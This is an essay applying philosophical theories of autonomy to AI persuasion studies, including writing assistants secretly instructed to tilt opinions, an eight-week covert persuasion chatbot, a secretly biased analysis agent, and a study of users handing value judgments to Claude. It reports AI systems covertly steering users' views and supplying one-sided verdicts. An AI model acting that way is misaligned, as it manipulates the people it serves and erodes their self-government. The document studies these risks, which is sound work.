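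If Nora changed her mind because she found the point about distant relatives convincing, the assistant persuaded her with a reason, although a selective one. But people who read the assistant's arguments as a list changed their opinions less than people who wrote with it, so part of the average shift came from the process of writing with the assistant. That part is a better candidate for subversion, because a good reason should be as convincing in a list as in an autocomplete suggestion. Nobody can say how much of Nora's own shift came from that process. Under Dworkin's later theory she is almost certainly still autonomous, since a few minutes of autocomplete will not have damaged her capacity to reflect.

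To apply Christman's test, we need to know how Nora would respond to the history of her opinion, and she is badly placed to supply that history. The experimenters know about the secret instruction, and that other people received the opposite one. They also have a log of every suggestion she saw and the answers of people who wrote without help. Nora has only her memory, and she may remember leaning towards social media all along. The story about her sister makes this worse, because Christman's test depends on whether a value has a place in the person's life story, and Nora has now connected this opinion to hers. Bhat and colleagues found that people often attached their own experiences to ideas that came from the assistant.

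Even the experimenters do not know whether she would have answered differently without the assistant. The 2023 results show that about ten more people in a hundred said social media is good after using the favourable assistant, but not which people answered differently because of it. In 2026 the team also measured opinions beforehand, which reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it, because people also change their minds for other reasons.

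### What anyone could tell her

The debriefing in the 2026 experiment came close to applying Christman's test. People learned immediately after writing that the assistant had been biased, and their opinions stayed where it had moved them. This doesn't necessarily mean that they accepted the change once they knew its history.

The failed warnings do not show that people failed to reflect, or that they passed Christman's test. Most participants who used the biased assistant denied that it had influenced them. Someone who believes that the assistant was biased but had no effect on her has learned something about the software, but nothing about her own opinion. The team also measured people's positions on the issue, not whether they felt alienated from those positions. A person could feel uneasy about her opinion but have no better one to report, or could think hard about the bias and decide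 that she agreed with the assistant anyway.

Christman requires an "adequately described" history, and descriptions of Nora's case could vary a great deal in detail. The experimenters might tell her any of the following:

- AI can make mistakes.
- This assistant was tilted.
- We instructed this assistant to argue that social media is good for society.
- Of the people who used it, 45% then said that social media is good, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.
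- Here is every suggestion you saw, next to what you wrote and what you told us a month ago.

Telling Nora that the assistant was tilted leaves out the direction of the tilt and its effect on people. On the evidence so far, such a general warning is not enough to undo a shift in opinion, and it gives her little to reflect on. The comparison between 45% and 35% is better, because it makes it harder for her to assume that such an assistant doesn't affect people like her. The record of her own session is better still. When Bhat and colleagues replayed each session to its writer, some interviewees recognised that their post had gone in a direction they had not planned.

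Those interviewees saw the record of their session before they learned that the assistant had a built-in stance. The debriefed participants in the 2026 experiment learned about the bias but apparently did not see a replay of their own session. An adequate description would include both the session record and the assistant's bias. If Nora had both and some weeks to think about them, her answer would be much better evidence of whether the opinion was hers.

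Outside a laboratory, much of this information does not exist. Jakesch and colleagues could trace their assistant's tilt to one line of instructions, but they note that a commercial model may be opinionated by accident, and that its opinions may vary with the user and the product. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) point out in *Autonomy by Design* that a neural network has a vast number of parameters, which usually do not correspond to anything recognisable in the world, so we do not know why it produces a particular output. Techniques for explaining such outputs exist, but in tests they did not help users tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

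It is easier to measure which way a model leans. *IssueBench* (2025) provides about 2.5 million realistic requests for writing help, covering 212 political issues. A developer could use them to find out whether a model tends to write negatively about, say, AI regulation. The measurement has to be made topic by topic, because *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a model's average political position can differ from its position on a particular topic. Labeling a model liberal would mislead someone writing about climate change if the model were conservative on that subject.

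A company could therefore tell Nora that its model favours social media, by how much, and perhaps how far such a lean shifts people's opinions on average. It could also show her a log of her session if it had kept one, but it usually could not tell her why the model leans that way. If an advertiser had paid for the lean, she would probably be angrier with the company than if the lean were accidental, but as Christman says, people can resent how they came to hold a view without rejecting it. The cause matters more where the lean might reflect good evidence. A model that writes mostly negatively about smoking is one-sided for a good reason, and a user who knew only that it was one-sided might reject a sound opinion.

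### Being able to notice a change

Buijsman and colleagues propose a minimum condition for cases like Nora's. They accept that philosophers disagree about what makes a change in values authentic, but they find it plausible that the person must at least be "in principle able to become aware" of the change. Otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments that shape how she sees the world and decides what to do. They cite the 2023 experiment as evidence that people take on a model's biases unconsciously, and they worry that many such shifts could add up until a person has values in tension with her core commitments. The change would then be hard to reverse, because she would have competing sets of values and some of them would weigh against reversing it.

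The experiment supports this worry less directly than it may seem. Jakesch and colleagues found that most people did not notice the tilt in the suggestions, but the proposed condition concerns whether a person *could* notice changes in herself. Someone might miss the tilt but realise that she had become keener on social media, or spot the tilt and wrongly believe that she had resisted it.

Whether Nora passes depends on what "in principle" means. If she has to be able to notice the change by looking inward, she may well fail, since her memory of her old opinion may have changed along with the opinion. But an adult who absorbed her parents' manners at four cannot notice that change by looking inward either, so much of an ordinary upbringing would fail too. If it is enough that someone could show Nora the change, she passes, because the experimenters have the log. But almost any change would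 then pass, since somebody could always have kept a record.

A version between these would require that a person be able to discover the change by means she actually has, such as old drafts, a diary or a history that the software stores. This separates cases usefully, but it has an odd consequence. If two women used the same assistant and changed in the same way, but only one kept a diary, only the diary keeper's new opinion could be authentic. It is hard to see how an unopened diary could make an opinion hers.

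The condition works better as a rule for designers than as a theory of when a value is one's own. If a company stores a user's earlier opinions and lets her compare them with her current ones, she can judge the change, as Buijsman and colleagues want. But she could not learn from this record what caused the change. Nora could discover that she had become more favourable to social media and attribute this to having thought about her sister.

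### Influence that has to stay hidden

Ben Colburn proposed a condition that concerns the cause directly. His *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision. Deciding for oneself requires endorsement, meaning that the person would judge the thing valuable if she reflected on it, and independence, meaning that nothing undermines that reflection. Colburn takes up Dworkin's challenge to say which influences undermine independence without merely listing them, and answers in part that covert influences do.

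An influence is covert, in his sense, if it explains a person's commitment only because it is hidden from her. Suppose a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film, and people leave wanting some. They think they want it because ice cream is delicious, but the real explanation is the hidden frames. If someone tells them about the frames, they may still want ice cream, but the explanation has to change. They either want it for other reasons now, or disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

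The word "only" in this definition excludes preferences that would survive if the person knew their explanations. People acquire most of their preferences without noticing, and Colburn does not want to condemn hunger, or the devotion of a cancer researcher who has never examined why she chose her career. Both would survive being explained, as would many of the preferences that parents instill. A man can learn that he values honesty because his mother praised him for it, and go on valuing honesty partly for that reason. Colburn's condition therefore avoids condemning ordinary upbringing more convincingly than the condition that people be able to notice a change.

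Colburn at first treated the absence of covert influence only as a necessary condition for independence. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn goes further and holds that preferences are authentic if and only if they have no covert explanation. Bruckner's *Colburn on Covert Influences* (2011) replied to Colburn's original paper that its argument does not establish that anything is wrong with covertly influenced preferences. A preference can be good to have even if the person did not choose it for herself.

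The writing assistants seem at first to pass Colburn's test easily. If their influence had depended on being hidden, warnings should have weakened it, but they had no effect. On this reading, Nora's opinion is independent. The reading also has the strange implication that the better an influence works on people who know about it, the less it threatens their autonomy.

But the participants who were warned knew only that the assistant was biased. Colburn's condition concerns whether Nora could keep her opinion for the same reason if she knew what that reason was. To find out, we would have to know how the suggestions changed her mind, which the 2026 experiments could not establish. Williams-Ceci described several possibilities to Dolan, and they lead to different verdicts.

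People may infer what they think from what they have written. If Nora did this, she took her own praise of social media as evidence that she liked it. She could do so only because she didn't realise how far the assistant had steered that praise, so the influence is covert and her opinion fails the test for autonomy.

Alternatively, the suggestions may have made the benefits of social media come to mind more easily than the harms. Even if Nora knew this, the benefits might still occur to her first. Since this influence does not need to be hidden to work, Colburn's condition would not rule out her opinion.

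People may also consciously adjust the opinion they report to match what they have written, because the mismatch is uncomfortable. Nora would know she was doing this, but she might see no need to if she realised how much of the text had come from the assistant. It is unclear whether this case would meet Colburn's condition.

The failed debriefing is slight evidence against the idea that people inferred their opinions from their own writing, since learning about the bias should have made them doubt the inference. But most of them did not believe the bias had affected what they wrote, so they had no reason to doubt that inference.

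## Eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot

Nora's opinion changed within the few minutes she spent writing about social media. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that a slower approach achieved very little. They tested a version of what many people fear more, a chatbot that persuades through occasional remarks over months of daily use.

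### One point in eight weeks

Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without telling them it was doing so. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third group also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

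Eight weeks of covert arguing shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. Some of that larger effect would probably fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the 21 points faded at the same rate, 8 or 9 would be left, still far more than the 1 point from covert arguing.

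Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger that AI persuasion poses to democracies, because researchers can assign participants to a persuasive conversation but a chatbot cannot force its users into one. Someone at home who wants a recipe just asks for the recipe. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had already stressed that people must first receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. Most experiments on AI persuasion guarantee that participants receive the message.

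Being covert may also have made the chatbot less persuasive by limiting how much information it could present. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters largely because it produced more information, faster. When they restricted it to human speed and message length, human experts with some coaching could match it. A chatbot that slips in a comment when the conversation turns to taxes can say much less than even the restricted AI could.

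The experiment counts against the assumption that influence must be strong because it is slow and hidden, but it does not show that hidden influence is weak. The writing assistants' hidden bias shifted opinions more in minutes than the chatbot did in eight weeks. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 data analysis specialists an AI agent that was secretly biased on several judgement calls, and the specialists chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. In both cases, people were working on the question the AI was biased about, so they could hardly avoid its influence. The covert and open conversations in the eight-week experiment differed in concealment and in how much arguing people heard, and I suspect the amount of arguing mattered more.

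The effect of covert persuasion on values over a similar period is still unknown. An economic policy may seldom come up in conversation, whereas a preference for security over adventure bears on jobs, holidays and money, so a chatbot would have many more chances to influence it. The covert chatbot also argued against what people already thought. A chatbot that agreed with its users and pushed their views a little further each time might meet less resistance.

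The comparison group also used a chatbot, so the 1-point difference measures only what the covert arguing added, not the full effect of using a chatbot for eight weeks. If ordinary chatbots make all their users slightly more individualistic, for example, that change would appear in both groups and cancel out.

We also cannot tell from a single figure whether the effect was still growing. The changes in moral judgement that Teng and colleagues produced had not faded after two weeks, although people who adjust their views to match other people's usually return to their original views within about three days. That gives some reason to think small shifts could add up, but nobody has shown that they do.

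### A model of drift

Even a weak influence can be hard to judge under theories of autonomy. If the influence continued steadily at the rate in the experiment, a shift of one standard deviation would take about four and a half years. That is a small part of a lifetime, and a person might find nothing to object to along the way.

In this illustrative model, the numbers are invented, and Ruth is the woman whose concern for privacy faded over a year of convenient suggestions. We assume that we can measure how relaxed she is about sharing personal information, and that her chatbot makes her 1 unit more relaxed each week. Her standard is how relaxed she thinks she ought to be. Her attitude and standard both start at 0, and she endorses her attitude as long as it is within 3 units of her standard.

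If her standard stays at 0, the gap grows by 1 unit a week. She still endorses her attitude in week 3, when the gap is exactly 3, but not in week 4. Perhaps she is annoyed with herself for having just given a shop her date of birth in exchange for a discount.

Now suppose that Ruth's standard follows her attitude. Each week, after her attitude has moved, the standard closes half the gap between them. The next week's gap is 1 plus half of this week's gap. If this week's gap is below 2, half of it is below 1, so the next week's gap is also below 2. Ruth therefore keeps endorsing her attitude, however far it moves.

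| Week | Attitude | Gap if her standard stays at 0 | Gap if her standard follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 (endorsement fails) | 1.875 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 1.99 |

Her standard does not have to follow this quickly. In the long run, the gap approaches the weekly movement divided by the share of the gap that her standard closes each week. If it closes a third, the gap approaches 3 but never exceeds it, so she still never objects. If it closes only a quarter, she objects in week 5. Whether she objects depends more on how fast her values move than on how far. She would object at once if a chatbot moved her 8 units in a single week, but she accepts the same movement over eight weeks. The small effect in the experiment is therefore only partly reassuring, because a weaker influence takes longer to move someone but is easier for her standard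 to keep up with.

People's real standards seem to follow their behaviour at least sometimes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research showing that people value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Participants' altered memories of their old opinions in the 2023 writing experiment suggest the same thing. But someone with a firm view of privacy, or a lawyer who enforces privacy rules for a living, might keep the same standard for decades.

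### Three tests on Ruth

If Ruth's standard does not change, all three theories handle her case reasonably well. On Frankfurt's test, her attitude is her own for the first three weeks but not in the fourth, when she no longer wants it to guide her. Dworkin would reach the same result by slightly different reasoning. The chatbot has not affected the standard she judges by, so her endorsement in the early weeks is independent of the chatbot, and by week 4 she no longer endorses the attitude. Her objection is also good evidence that she can still reflect critically. On Christman's theory, she is alienated from her attitude in week 4, before anyone has told her how it arose.

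If her standard follows, she passes Frankfurt's test every week. She may even be wholehearted throughout.

Dworkin's 1981 formula looks more promising, because the chatbot has now helped to produce the endorsement as well as the attitude. But this often happens in ordinary life. A man who takes up running to please his girlfriend often ends up believing that exercise matters, and we do not usually think he has lost his independence. To apply Dworkin's condition, we would have to know how the weekly suggestions worked on Ruth. They might have given her reasons she could inspect and reject, which is how Simon (2026) describes persuasion in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, or they might have deceived her. The numbers in the table would be the same either way. Dworkin's later theory does not help here, since Ruth may be as able to revise her views in December as she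 was in January, even though she does not want to.

Christman would ask how she responds to the history. Suppose we tell her in week 8 that a chatbot moved her attitude from 0 to 8. By then her standard has reached about 7. She therefore accepts her present attitude, which is 1 unit away from it, but not her original one, which is 7 units away. Any discomfort she feels at the news will be with her January self, who now seems rather paranoid to her.

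The history makes no difference because Ruth's standard concerns only what her attitude should be. Learning where the attitude came from changes neither one, so the gap between them stays the same. If she learned that the chatbot had lied about how companies use her data, she might well change her mind, but anyone could correct the lie without mentioning the chatbot. The history can still change the verdict if Ruth also holds another standard. She may have kept her January standard, for example as a rule she once wrote down and still means to follow, and her attitude is 8 units off by that standard. Or she may have a view about how values should arise, such as that a company should not adjust her values for its own convenience, and the weekly suggestions may not have changed that view.

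Some people evidently have views of this second kind. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which people discussed British policy issues with a persuasive chatbot. Disclosing its persuasive intent beforehand made it less persuasive. In one version, people saw the chatbot's instructions word for word. But they learned this before the conversation, while they still had their old opinions to defend. Ruth would learn about the chatbot afterwards, and a year of taking its advice might also have made her more relaxed about chatbots.

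A person can also use an attitude's history to predict where it is going. Suppose Ruth has kept her original standard and learns in week 3 that her attitude has been moving by 1 unit a week. She still accepts the attitude, but she can see that she won't for much longer, so she might turn the suggestions off. If her standard were moving with her attitude, the same forecast would not worry her, because she would expect to like the attitude she ends up with, or at least would have no reason to think she wouldn't.

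### Whether a life story helps

Christman's 2009 test also requires the attitude to fit into the person's life story, which includes their past. Ruth may remember organising a petition against cameras in her street, or promising her brother, after a thief stole his identity, that she would always be careful. If she still feels bound by that promise, she has kept an earlier standard as part of her life story.

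But people can remember a standard they no longer hold, and "I used to worry about that sort of thing" fits easily into a life story. Gradual change is easier to fit into a story than sudden change. Beth's story has a break where the brainwashers changed her values, whereas Ruth's is about a woman who became more easygoing. Each month follows naturally from the one before, and she could tell the story with hardly any mention of the chatbot.

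Telling a life story may also bring out a person's view about how values should arise. People like their changes of mind to have causes they would tell their friends about. Ruth might be happy to say that she relaxed after learning how encryption works, but embarrassed to say that an app kept suggesting it. Her embarrassment would be a reason to doubt that the attitude is hers. Yet someone else might tell the story of the app without embarrassment. Telling a life story can remind people of standards they already have, but Christman's narrative condition does not provide a standard to someone who lacks one.

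His requirement of reflection under varied conditions might do better. *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (Baumann 2008) explains it with the example of Hanna, who has a strong urge to compete with other people. If her attitude to this urge keeps changing across situations or over time, being comfortable with it today does not make it her own. We might therefore count January among the conditions under which Ruth has to reflect. She would have rejected her December attitude then, so she would fail the requirement. But this reading would also disqualify everyone who has ever permanently changed their mind. Ruth also differs from Hanna in that her attitude has moved steadily in one direction instead of going back and forth.

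Baumann also reports a test Christman suggests for whether someone's reflection is independent. The person must be able to imagine realistically that she would choose otherwise if she sincerely valued the alternative. Ruth can do this easily by recalling what she was like a year ago. A person whose upbringing had made other lives unthinkable would fail this test, but drift does not have to make anything unthinkable.

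### Judging steps and judging trajectories

Examining Ruth at more dates would make no difference if the standard by which she judges her values changes along with them, because she would pass every time. Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, recommends something like this repeated examination for people who have grown up under oppression. She would examine whether a person was competent, and whether a choice connected with that person's own values, in the past, the present and the future. A wife who defers to her husband, for example, might have chosen this freely at twenty and have lost any real ability to reconsider by forty, and an examination at a single date could miss the loss.

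Each of these examinations measures a step against the standard she has at the time. The trajectory, meaning all the steps taken together, can be objectionable even if no single step is. Chatbots tend to be engineered for the step-by-step approach. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalised assistants take a user's currently inferred preferences as their target and fail to account for changes in the user. An assistant built this way would adjust to Ruth every week and, by its own measure, serve her well all year.

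But we can only judge a trajectory from some point of view, and Ruth's point of view in January differs from hers in December. Her January view isn't the right one to judge by just because the chatbot had not influenced her yet. A boy of eight might be appalled to learn that he will one day prefer conversation to football, even though such a change is a normal part of growing up.

The same problem has come up in AI design. Kanwal and Tran discuss work by Carroll and colleagues, who showed that the training method affects whether a system favours a person's earlier or later preferences. A system that imitates people's past behaviour favours their early preferences, while one that learns from their ratings of its answers favours the preferences they have after using it. Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that would allow only conduct at least as good as doing nothing, judged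 by every set of preferences the person might have. Ruth's chatbot would fail, since her January preferences count against it. But doing nothing always satisfies the rule and hardly anything else does, so a system that followed it would often have to leave people alone.

### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran want a rule that allows AI to influence people but limits how it does so over time. Alignment, in AI research, usually means getting a system to do what people want, and most of that research treats what people want as fixed. Kanwal and Tran instead borrow from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems that change. They describe a person at each moment by her circumstances, beliefs and preferences. The preferences form layers, from passing wants through goals and identity to values. The AI's actions, and the way its designers have it present things,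 help determine her beliefs and preferences at the next moment. A trajectory is the whole sequence of these moments.

The AI should try to improve the person's wellbeing over the trajectory, but only within five limits:

1. *Inner coherence.* The total conflict between the layers of her preferences must stay below a set level.
2. *Reflective endorsement.* Looking back with the preferences she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with the path, in the sense of preferring a different one that was readily available.
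3. *Bounded influence.* Her preferences must not move too far from where they would have gone under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
4. *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences must not be expected to grow.
5. *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open, including her ability to come to want something else.

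Inner coherence is closest to the test proposed by Frankfurt, whose 1971 paper Kanwal and Tran cite, and it has the same weakness. If we count the gap between Ruth's attitude and her standard as conflict, the total over eight weeks is 36 when her standard stays fixed and about 14 when it follows her attitude. By this measure, the chatbot treats Ruth better if it changes her standard as well as her attitude.

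Reflective endorsement resembles Christman's test in that the person looks back on how she came to hold a value, but she must approve of both the value and the path to it. If a kinder teacher was available, Christman's pianist would prefer a different path, so the limit would count against the actual teacher even though the love of music is the pianist's own. That seems right, because a rule for teachers and chatbots should cover their methods as well as their results. The limit does not help Ruth, because she looks back with her final preferences and is satisfied. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a longer window instead. If the window reached back to January, the limit would count against Ruth's drift, but also against the change in the man whose friend argued him out of his contempt for foreigners.

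The limits on factual error and lost options are closer to Dworkin's view, because they protect a person's reasoning and her ability to revise what she wants. They would rule out a chatbot that misled Ruth about data theft, but might not rule out one that gave her only true and useful tips.

Bounded influence has no real counterpart in the three theories, and it is the only one of the five limits that Ruth's drift is sure to violate. Suppose that without the chatbot her attitude would have stayed at 0. Her attitude moves further from this baseline every week and eventually passes any fixed limit, whatever she thinks about the change. Kanwal and Tran describe part of the limit as a cap on how fast preferences may change, but their formula caps the distance from the baseline at each moment. This is fortunate, because a cap on speed alone would let her attitude move 1 unit a week forever. They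 also set a budget for the sum of these distances over the whole period, so a change of 1 unit that lasts eight weeks uses as much of it as a change of 8 units that lasts one week.

However, the formula can miss influence because it compares average outcomes. If a chatbot chose at random whether to push Ruth towards caution or away from it, the two possible effects could cancel out in the average. The measured influence would then be zero, even if she ended up far from where she began.

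A larger difficulty is that the limit concerns how much a person changes, not how the change comes about. A year of good teaching may change a student more than a year of flattery. Kanwal and Tran allow for this by letting the baseline vary, so that we might compare an AI tutor with a human one. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. But then whether a change exceeds the limit depends mostly on which baseline we choose. If we compare Ruth's chatbot with an honest adviser, we have to decide what an honest adviser would have said to her, which brings us back to Dworkin's problem of telling good influences from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about which changes in people's moral preferences an AI should follow. To separate legitimate changes from illegitimate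 ones, the AI's designers need to understand what caused them.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they do not settle how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction or distance, how much of each to tolerate, or which baseline to use. They say these choices involve value judgements as well as facts. Someone also has to estimate people's preferences, which nobody can observe directly, and asking people about their preferences can change them. For example, asking Ruth every Monday how much privacy matters might keep her standard from changing.

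No one can observe the year Ruth would have had without her chatbot, either. Researchers can use experiments to get a baseline for groups, as Velez and colleagues did by giving some people an unmodified chatbot. A company could run the same kind of trial for each update, using the previous version as the baseline, to check that the new version did not move people too far. But if it compared each version only with the one before, every update could stay within the limit while the shifts added up to one as large as Ruth's.

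## Users who hand value judgments to a chatbot

Unlike Ruth, who never asked her chatbot how much privacy should matter to her, some people ask chatbots for value judgments directly. They ask whether they were wrong to skip a sister's wedding, whether a husband deserves another chance, or whether they are good people, and many accept the answer.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for exchanges like these in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, were at the University of Toronto. Anthropic was helping to assess its own product, using its own models, but the researchers published their instructions so that others could repeat the work.

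To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded irrelevant ones, such as requests for help with code, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each of these from "none" to "severe" using written rules and described what happened in it. Software then grouped similar descriptions and summarised each group. On 50 conversations that a person had also rated, Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. The figures are accurate enough to distinguish rare patterns from common ones, but not to determine whether a particular conversation was mild or moderate.

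### Potential and actual distortion

Sharma and colleagues hold that a conversation disempowers someone if it makes her beliefs less accurate, her value judgments inauthentic or her actions a poor match for her values. They use "values" to mean lasting principles, in Schwartz's sense. Their example of an inauthentic judgment involves a plan to clear a forest. A woman knows that the forest is ecologically important, but while talking to a chatbot she comes under pressure, without noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. Her judgment is inauthentic because, although she has the facts right, she judges them by a standard that is not her own.

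A transcript seldom shows what a user valued before the conversation, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion. This potential exists when a user delegates moral judgments to the chatbot, whose values could then override her own. The researchers compare this to a patient's reliance on a doctor, which gives the doctor power but does not show that the doctor misuses it.

For value judgments, Anthropic gives these rates in its summary of the study:

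| Potential | What happens in the conversation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | The user occasionally wants the chatbot's opinion on a question of value but keeps the last word | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the chatbot as the judge of right and wrong | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |

At the severe rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 such cases daily. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was more common, at 1 in 1,300 conversations, and severe potential for distorted actions was less common, at 1 in 6,000.

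The figures by area of life combine all three kinds of distortion. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% on health, and about 5% on society and culture. The chart in Anthropic's summary shows slightly higher rates, including about 9.5% for relationships. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

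In the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorted value judgments, nearly all users explicitly asked the chatbot for a verdict, and few disputed it. The chatbot most often judged someone's character, typically that of a partner or relative described only by the user.

The mild category includes a lot of ordinary moral advice. In one example accompanying the rules, a user admits to having ghosted someone after three dates, and the chatbot replies that this was disrespectful and immature. A blunt friend or a mother might say the same, so a test that ruled out every such reply would also rule out ordinary upbringing. The severe category is more worrying, and its examples include a user who asks more than 40 times in one conversation whether the chatbot thinks he is a good person.

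The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually occurred. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no case of a distorted value judgment. How reassuring that is depends on what they would have counted as one.

### The coding rules

Under the rules, a value judgment counts as actually distorted only if the user adopted a moral stance from the conversation and later expressed regret, discomfort or disavowal because of the chatbot's influence. The researchers also list changes that do not count, and their choices resemble parts of all three theories of autonomy.

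A user does not hand over a value judgment when a chatbot helps him articulate a value he already held. Suppose a chatbot asks a man why a job offer bothers him, and he realises that he does not want to miss the evenings with his daughters. This exemption is close to Frankfurt's view, because the man now sees more clearly what he wants to be moved by. But Frankfurt would not require him to have held the value before the conversation, and that requirement makes the exemption partly historical.

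A change of values that follows from a factual correction does not count either. A woman might despise her brother for missing their father's funeral until she learns that he was in hospital. Dworkin would agree that the correction does not threaten her independence, since it improves her reflection. But the rule does not settle cases where a chatbot selects true facts to favour one side. A writing assistant could mislead Nora this way without making any false suggestions.

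The researchers also exempt genuine moral learning, in which a user thinks a view over and comes to regard it as her own. They treat it as a good sign when a user pushes back, and "I've decided" as a better sign than "you convinced me". This combines Dworkin's concern for critical reflection with Frankfurt's concern for endorsement. But an honest person also says "you convinced me" after losing an argument, as the man whose friend argued him out of his contempt for foreigners might well do.

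The classifier's requirement of regret comes closest to Christman's non-alienation. The user has to connect her unhappiness with the chatbot's influence, as in "You made me think X was okay, but it's not who I am". This is very nearly what Christman means by repudiating a value in light of its history. But his test concerns how a person *would* respond if she reflected, whereas the classifier can count only people who did respond, in writing, in the same conversation.

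One of the rules for measuring the potential for distorted value judgments avoids this restriction. If a chatbot recommends a job because the user has said she values stability, it is applying her own values. If it recommends the job because the job pays more, and she has not said that pay is her priority, it has introduced the premise that money should come first, and the researchers count this towards the potential for distortion. Like Dworkin's condition, this rule concerns where the standard behind a judgment came from. Anyone with the transcript can apply it, whether or not the user regrets anything. It still identifies only a risk, since good advice often introduces a consideration the person had neglected.

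### "It wasn't me"

Denise, a hypothetical user, has always believed in being patient with people she loves. She tells a chatbot that her boyfriend has cancelled their weekend for the third time, and asks whether she is wrong to be angry. The chatbot calls him manipulative, says that self-respect has to come first and drafts a message ending the relationship. Denise thinks this is exactly right, gives the reply a thumbs-up and sends the message. Two days later, after a miserable exchange with him, she returns to the conversation and writes, "it wasn't me".

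Denise's words come from about 50 real conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe. In these conversations, people had sent romantic interests, relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted or coached. The researchers classified these cases as distorted actions. Denise's case also involves a value, because the chatbot had supplied the ranking of self-respect over patience that she acted on.

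On Frankfurt's test, this ranking is Denise's own on Tuesday, when she wants it to guide her and has no inclination to change it, but not on Thursday. These verdicts are consistent because they concern different moments. But Denise wants to know whether the message she sent on Tuesday expressed her values. On Frankfurt's test it did, whatever she has realised since, so "It wasn't me" is false.

Frankfurt could accept that result. People change their minds, and someone who could disown on Thursday whatever she did on Tuesday could never be held responsible for anything. Again, the reply works better for responsibility than for self-government, because a chatbot would only need to win Denise's approval for two days to meet Frankfurt's test.

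Some of the real users wrote instead that they should have listened to their own intuition, which suggests that they had doubts when they sent the message. If Denise had such a doubt on Tuesday, she may not have been satisfied with the chatbot's ranking, and Frankfurt could say that the ranking was not hers even then.

Dworkin asks what happened to Denise's thinking on Tuesday, and the transcript is unusually good evidence of that. It shows that she asked for a verdict, that the chatbot had heard only her side, and that she accepted the word "manipulative" without asking for a reason. It doesn't show why she accepted it. Odysseus also gave up control, but he had already decided what he wanted the sailors to hold him to, whereas Denise let the chatbot decide what she should want. She still counts as autonomous under Dworkin's later theory, because on Thursday she is plainly able to question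 the advice.

On Christman's test, Denise's regret on Thursday is only evidence of whether the ranking was hers on Tuesday. The test depends on how she would have responded that Tuesday if she had thought long and clearly about the ranking and the conversation that produced it. She can reread every word of the exchange, so she knows the history of her judgment far better than Nora knew hers. But by Thursday she also knows how her boyfriend reacted, and if he had apologised and changed his ways, she might have been glad she sent the message.

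The rules for value judgments exclude people who regret an action only because it turned out badly, since such regret is different from alienation from a value. The rules for actions are looser, and a user who sent a message the chatbot had drafted and now has a damaged relationship would qualify.

Regret can be less authentic than the decision it concerns. Suppose Denise's boyfriend has frightened her for years and answers her message with threats. If she then writes that the message wasn't really her, she may be speaking out of fear. Christman lists intimidation among the factors that distort reflection, so he could set aside what she says on Thursday and take Tuesday's decision more seriously. A classifier given only her words would probably label her action as distorted.

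### Approval at the time

Users of Claude can rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifier on about 564,000 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Of the ratings, 79.8% were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion were rated positively more often than average, whether it concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. This pattern was consistent across areas of life.

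A thumbs-up is the closest thing in these data to a test of present endorsement, but the user is endorsing a reply rather than a value. People who rate replies also differ from users in general, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked them to answer the question themselves. They may have liked being told what to think, or they may just have liked the chatbot's warm tone.

Approval fell below average where the classifier found signs of actual distortion in value judgments or actions. Anthropic regards the gap between how people see these conversations at the time and how they see them afterwards as a core part of the problem. Users like Denise do experience such a gap, but the way the classifier works partly produces the gap in the statistics. The classifier counts these distortions as actual only when it finds signs of regret, and people who regret following advice seldom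 praise it. For value judgments, the researchers also had no confirmed example against which to check the classifier.

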